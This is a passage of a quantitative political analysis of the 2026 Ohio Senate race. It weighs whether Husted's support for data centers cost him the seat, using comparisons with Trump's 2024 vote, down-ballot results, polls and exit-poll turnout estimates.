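Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans: Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. (Stevenson's election-night story also lists Georgia and New Hampshire, but Democrats already held both.) In 2024, Trump lost Maine, won North Carolina by less than 10 points, and won the other seven states by at least 10. Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932.

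Ohio doesn't stand out among those states. One way to check is to compare each Republican's share of the vote with Trump's share in the same state two years earlier.

| State | Republican candidate | Trump, 2024 | Senate, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Jim Risch | 66.9% | 56.5% | −10.4 |
| Ohio | Jon Husted | 55.1% | 44.9% | −10.2 |
| Arkansas | Tom Cotton | 64.2% | 54.2% | −10.0 |
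| Alabama | Barry Moore | 64.6% | 54.7% | −9.9 |
| Kentucky | Andy Barr | 64.5% | 55.0% | −9.5 |
| Louisiana | Julia Letlow | 60.2% | 50.9% | −9.3 |
| Florida | Ashley Moody | 56.1% | 50.9% | −5.2 |

Husted ran about 10 points behind Trump, but so did Republicans in five states where opponents had not spent the summer attacking them over data centers. Those Republicans won because Trump had done better in their states than in Ohio. Their similar shortfall is probably the best evidence against the NRSC's claim that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else.

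The comparison slightly understates Husted's losses, though, because losing 10 points from 55 means losing a larger fraction of voters than losing 10 from 65. Husted lost about 18.5 percent of Trump's share, while the other five lost around 15 or 16 percent. If he had lost the same fraction, he would have finished with about 46.6 percent. Even if the extra 1.7 points had all come from Brown, Brown would still have finished ahead by 2 points.

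Florida's result points the other way. Like Husted, Moody was an appointed senator running in a special election, in a big state that Trump had carried by a little over 10 points. Her share of the vote was only 5 points below Trump's, and she won narrowly. If Husted had done as well relative to Trump, he would have had about 50 percent and probably won. Something about Ohio may therefore have cost him the race, but his opponent, a three-term former senator, is at least as obvious an explanation as data centers.

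### The other races on Ohio's ballot

Ohioans also elected a governor, other state officers and 15 members of the US House that day. Democrats won every statewide office except auditor.

| Contest | Democratic lead |
|---|---|
| Governor | almost 8 points |
| US Senate | 5.3 points |
| US House, all districts combined | 3.1 points |
| State treasurer | 1.6 points |
| Attorney general | 1.2 points |

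The treasurer's and attorney general's races are a useful baseline for Brown's result because voters usually know little about those candidates and mostly follow their party. John Kulewicz became the first Democrat to win the attorney general's office since 2008, and Seth Walsh the first to win the treasurer's since 2006. If their results are typical, an ordinary Democrat in Ohio in 2026 could expect to win by a point or two, and Brown did about 4 points better.

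Those 4 points are the combined effect of all the causes specific to the Senate race, including Brown's reputation, Husted's record on data centers, the bribery case and the Wexner donations. Even if data centers accounted for all 4 points, Brown would have won narrowly without them.

There are two objections to this argument. Anger about data centers may have helped Democrats all over the ballot, in which case it also contributed to the 1 or 2 points. Husted also had advantages that an ordinary Republican lacked, including a Senate seat, years of publicity and $200 million of outside help. With those, he might have been expected to run ahead of the rest of his party, so his real penalty could be larger than 4 points.

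The vote totals give some support to the second objection. Brown received only 14,644 more votes than Kulewicz, but Husted received 181,678 fewer than Keith Faber, the Republican candidate for attorney general. The two races differed mainly because fewer people voted for the Republican for Senate, as one would expect if Husted had some liability. But one would also expect this because the Senate race included a Libertarian and an independent, and the attorney general's race had neither. Some of Faber's voters would surely have chosen a Libertarian if one had been running.

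### Acton and Ramaswamy

The governor's race comes closest to a test of whether Husted's record on data centers mattered, because Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate, had no such record. "I had no part in these past projects," Ramaswamy wrote in an August post quoted by Downs, adding that he was not "pro-data center". He proposed halting new projects and giving people who lived near them free electricity and lower property taxes, which made his plan much more generous than Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act.

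Amy Acton, a former state health director, promised a conditional moratorium. She also wanted to steer data centers toward abandoned industrial sites and limit their tax incentives.

Acton beat Ramaswamy by nearly eight points and became the first woman elected governor of Ohio, according to *2026 election in Ohio delivered close races, surprise endings and historic results* (Kasler, 2026). Ramaswamy did worse than Husted, though he should have done better if recruiting data centers was why Husted lost.

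Supporters of the data center explanation can reasonably reply that Acton went further than Brown, so voters who cared most about the issue had more reason to choose her. Those voters may also have doubted that Ramaswamy, a billionaire entrepreneur, would halt construction, and he had other weaknesses unrelated to electricity. But the result does show that a Republican could have a clean record on data centers and an aggressive plan to control them, and still lose Ohio by a comfortable margin.

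The timing also fits poorly with the data center explanation. In Fox's June poll, a month before the first ad, Brown led by 8 points and Acton by 1. In November, Acton did better than Brown.

### Polls before and after the ads

Fox's surveys showed Brown's lead unchanged after the first month of ads, but other pollsters found movement. Five organizations polled the race both before July and in the final weeks: Fox, Emerson College, Bowling Green State University, Echelon Insights, and the New York Times with Siena University.

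| Pollster | Before the ads | Final weeks | Change toward Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green | Husted +3 (April) | Brown +6 (early October) | 9 |
| Times/Siena | Husted +3 (June) | Brown +5 (November 1) | 8 |
| Echelon Insights | Husted +6 (April) | Tied (October) | 6 |
| Emerson | Husted +3 (December 2025) | Husted +2 (November 1) | 1 |
| Fox News | Brown +8 (June) | Brown +7 (October) | −1 |

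The average change is 4.6 points toward Brown. Sampling error on that average is about 5 points, so Brown probably gained ground after the spring, but he may have gained very little. Some of these pollsters switched from polling registered voters to polling likely voters between the two surveys, which could account for part of the change.

This is stronger evidence that the ads worked than the Fox polls alone provided. A gain of 4 or 5 points would nearly equal the final margin. But Husted's side was also advertising heavily, the president remained unpopular, and Acton was also gaining, even though her opponent hadn't recruited data centers. The polls can't separate the effect of the ads from the general movement toward Democrats.

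### What voters told the exit pollsters

Data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters nationally, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, nationally and in every Senate battleground.

CBS News says this opposition benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed data centers voted for Democratic candidates. That majority doesn't show a benefit, because Democrats won about 53 percent of the national Senate vote. If opponents of data centers had voted exactly like everybody else, most of them would still have voted for Democrats. To show an effect, a pollster would need to find that opponents were more likely to vote Democratic than other voters of the same party and background, and preferably that they had changed their minds.

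Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In the June poll of Ohioans, too, dislike of data centers was common among people who did not intend to vote for a Democrat.

The vote closely followed opinions of Trump. In the networks' Ohio exit poll, 57 percent of voters disapproved of him and 41 percent approved. Brown won 85 percent of those who disapproved and 3 percent of those who approved, so nearly all of his votes came from people who disapproved of Trump. Most of them were Democrats who would have disapproved of any Republican, so the figure overstates how much Trump hurt Husted. Still, Husted needed more than the one in ten he won among voters who disapproved of Trump, because they were a clear majority in the state.

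The same poll asked people how they had voted for president in 2024. Forty-nine percent said Trump and 43 percent said Kamala Harris. That is a gap of 6 points in a state that Trump carried by 11.2, which suggests that many of his voters stayed home. The effect on the Senate race can be estimated by keeping each group's behavior the same but restoring the 2024 electorate, in which Trump had 55.1 percent, Harris 43.9 and other candidates 1:

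- **Brown:** 43.9 × 0.96 + 55.1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.46 = 48.1 percent
- **Husted:** 43.9 × 0.01 + 55.1 × 0.86 + 1 × 0.18 = 48.0 percent

With the 2024 electorate, then, the race would have been a tie. Turnout alone could account for Brown's whole margin.

People sometimes misreport their past votes, and some may prefer not to recall voting for a president they now dislike. If so, turnout mattered less than this calculation implies, and more Trump voters changed sides. Anger about data centers could also have kept some Republicans at home, but the president's party usually has trouble turning out its voters in a midterm anyway.

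About 10 percent of Trump's 2024 voters backed Brown. They made up roughly 5 percent of the electorate, or 230,000 people. To have decided the race by winning over Trump voters, Brown's ads would have to have persuaded more than half of this group. Brown had already attracted many Trump voters in 2024, when his margin was 7.6 points better than Harris's and data centers were not a campaign issue.

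### The bribery case and the Wexner donations

According to the Associated Press, Brown "relentlessly" attacked Husted over his support for data centers, his ties to the House Bill 6 scandal, and donations he took from Les Wexner, a retail billionaire who once employed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

The scandal involved $60 million in bribes connected to the utility FirstEnergy and the 2019 law. Nobody has accused Husted of a crime, according to The Vindicator's *Brown defeats Husted to flip Senate seat* (2026), but he faced a call to testify in the criminal trial of two former executives, including Chuck Jones, FirstEnergy's former chief executive. The case was in an Akron courtroom that spring, and the Associated Press's *Republicans plan big spending to keep Ohio's Senate seat* (2026) listed it among the party's problems in April, three months before the first data center ad.

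This attack is very hard to separate from the one about data centers, since in both, voters heard that Husted had helped powerful companies at the expense of people who pay electric bills. Brown moved from one explanation to the other within about a week in July. The two attacks probably worked together, if they worked at all, because a voter angry about a $200 bill could blame Husted without knowing how much of it came from a coal plant subsidy and how much from a capacity auction.

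The effect of the Wexner donations is even harder to assess. They fit Brown's general argument that Husted was too close to rich and powerful people, but no published poll shows how many voters heard about them or cared.

### Prices, tariffs and the war

The Vindicator attributes Brown's new opening among rural and working-class voters to Trump's tariffs, his trade war with Canada and the war with Iran, which made fuel much more expensive. In exit polls, Husted still won rural voters by 60 to 35 and voters without a college degree by 51 to 44. Brown may have lost these groups by less than he did in 2024, which is often enough to win a statewide race.

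Before the vote, David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson that a Brown victory would begin as "a reaction to Trump". He said disapproval of the president exceeded approval by 20 points; the gap in the exit poll was 16. Niven thought that losing in such conditions would force Ohio Democrats to start again from nothing, which suggests he expected a candidate as strong as Brown to be able to win without any other advantage.

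The issue of prices also overlaps with that of data centers, since the war and data centers both add to electric bills. A list of voters' most important issues therefore can't show how much of the result was due to data centers.

Trump and Vance defended data centers at several rallies for Husted, and technology companies paid for advertising to support the message. This was close to what the NRSC had asked the industry for in August. It evidently wasn't enough, though Husted might have lost by more without it. The rallies also reminded voters that he sided with the data centers. The Associated Press reported that late in the campaign Trump became "fixated" on Husted's athletic physique, which probably didn't help Husted on the issue of electricity prices.

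### Did places with disputed projects swing more?

If data centers moved votes, Brown should have gained most where people were fighting over one. A good test would compare his gains since 2024 in every township with a disputed project to those in similar townships without one. County and district results allow only a crude version of this comparison.

Brown carried seven counties that had voted Republican in the seat's last regular election: Delaware, Erie, Lake, Mahoning, Portage, Trumbull and Wood. Trumbull includes Lordstown, the village that banned data centers in November 2025. Delaware, in the Columbus suburbs, hadn't voted for a Democratic Senate candidate since 1986. Both results could fit a data center effect, but Brown improved by 9 points statewide between 2024 and 2026, and a shift that large will flip closely divided counties with or without a data center dispute.

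Husted won the 2nd congressional district by 58 percent to 36 in southern Ohio, where Ports Pike and the Adams County proposal have drawn attention. Anger about data centers did not turn the area Democratic, but it could have cut Husted's lead there. The district total can't show whether it did, because Ohio redrew its congressional map after 2024.

Brown also carried only the eight congressional districts that Democratic House candidates won. If data centers had produced a coalition of Democrats and rural conservatives, one might have expected him to win a district that the Democratic House candidate lost. He lost the 8th district, north of Cincinnati, by only a point.

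### Ballot measures and races elsewhere

Local ballot measures measure opinion on data centers more directly, because voters don't have to choose a party at the same time. Ashville's residents voted against their project in November. Nationwide, voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centers, according to The Columbus Focal's *Ohio Voters Reject Data Center Expansion at the Ballot Box* (2026), although the headline refers only to Ohio. The article doesn't include the number of measures that failed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The places that held votes were also presumably those with the strongest opposition.

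The Columbus Focal also lists winning candidates who had criticized data centers. Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race, Jon Ossoff kept his seat in Georgia, and James Talarico won in Texas. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised to pause new construction. These candidates are all Democrats who ran in a very good year for Democrats, so their wins are weak evidence that criticizing data centers helped them.

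Republicans who opposed data centers did less well. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's opponent, lost after calling for a one-year moratorium, and Ramaswamy lost after promising a halt. An industry-funded ad campaign supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, but she lost a seat that Republicans had expected to keep.

Party affiliation explains all of these results at least as well as data centers do. None of the races had a Republican critic of the industry running against a Democrat who defended it, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Primaries are more informative because the candidates belong to the same party, so Chuck Gray's victory in Wyoming and Burt Jones's defeat in Georgia are better evidence that the issue can move votes than any result on November 3, though those races also involved other issues.

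The construction unions known to have switched to Husted did so months before Brown's first ad, so the timing doesn't support the Columbus Focal's claim that the attack on data centers lost him some of his longtime union allies.

### Did the memo's forecast come true?

The NRSC made two predictions about a Husted defeat. The industry would get the blame, and politicians elsewhere would take Ohio as a warning.

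The Associated Press listed data centers first among the reasons for Brown's victory. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (Miller, 2026) called the industry the "clear loser" of the year, aside from parties and candidates. Brown encouraged this interpretation in his victory speech by saying that he did not work for utility companies, data centers or Wall Street. In the parts of his concession that the Associated Press quoted, Husted spoke about the country's founding ideals and did not explain his defeat.

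Investors also seem to have noticed. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5, and CBS News titled a video about the drop "Americans rebuke data center development". But traders had other worries that week, including how AI companies would pay for what they planned to build.

Blame of this kind needs very little evidence, and a journalist who wanted to blame tariffs had no leaked Republican memo to cite.

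A month after the election, it is too early to judge the second prediction. Politicians who want to restrict data centers now hold more offices, but most of them made their promises before the Ohio result was known. Bottoms, for example, had promised a pause before Husted lost. Evidence for the prediction would be politicians who supported data centers in October, then turned against them after the election and cited Ohio as the reason.

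Officials may still take Ohio as a warning, even though Husted probably would have lost without the data center issue. If the issue might be worth even 1 or 2 points, rather than 5, and supporting data centers wins few votes, opposing them is the safer choice for a cautious officeholder.

Ohio's legislature will be an early test. Republicans held 65 of the 99 seats in the state House before the election and will have 53 in January. Recounts alone gave Democrats three more seats (Kasler, 2026, *Election results headed for certification, with winners in three Ohio House races*). Overriding a governor's veto takes 60 votes in the House, so Republicans will need Democratic votes to do it.

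House Bill 646, which stalled in June, had to pass by the end of December or start again in the new session. Starting again might not hurt its chances. Speaker Matt Huffman said in June that his members wanted to end the data center tax break completely. DeWine, who vetoed a repeal in 2025, is leaving office, and Acton also wants to limit the incentives, so a repeal would probably no longer face a veto. But it would probably leave existing agreements alone, as the 2025 version would have.
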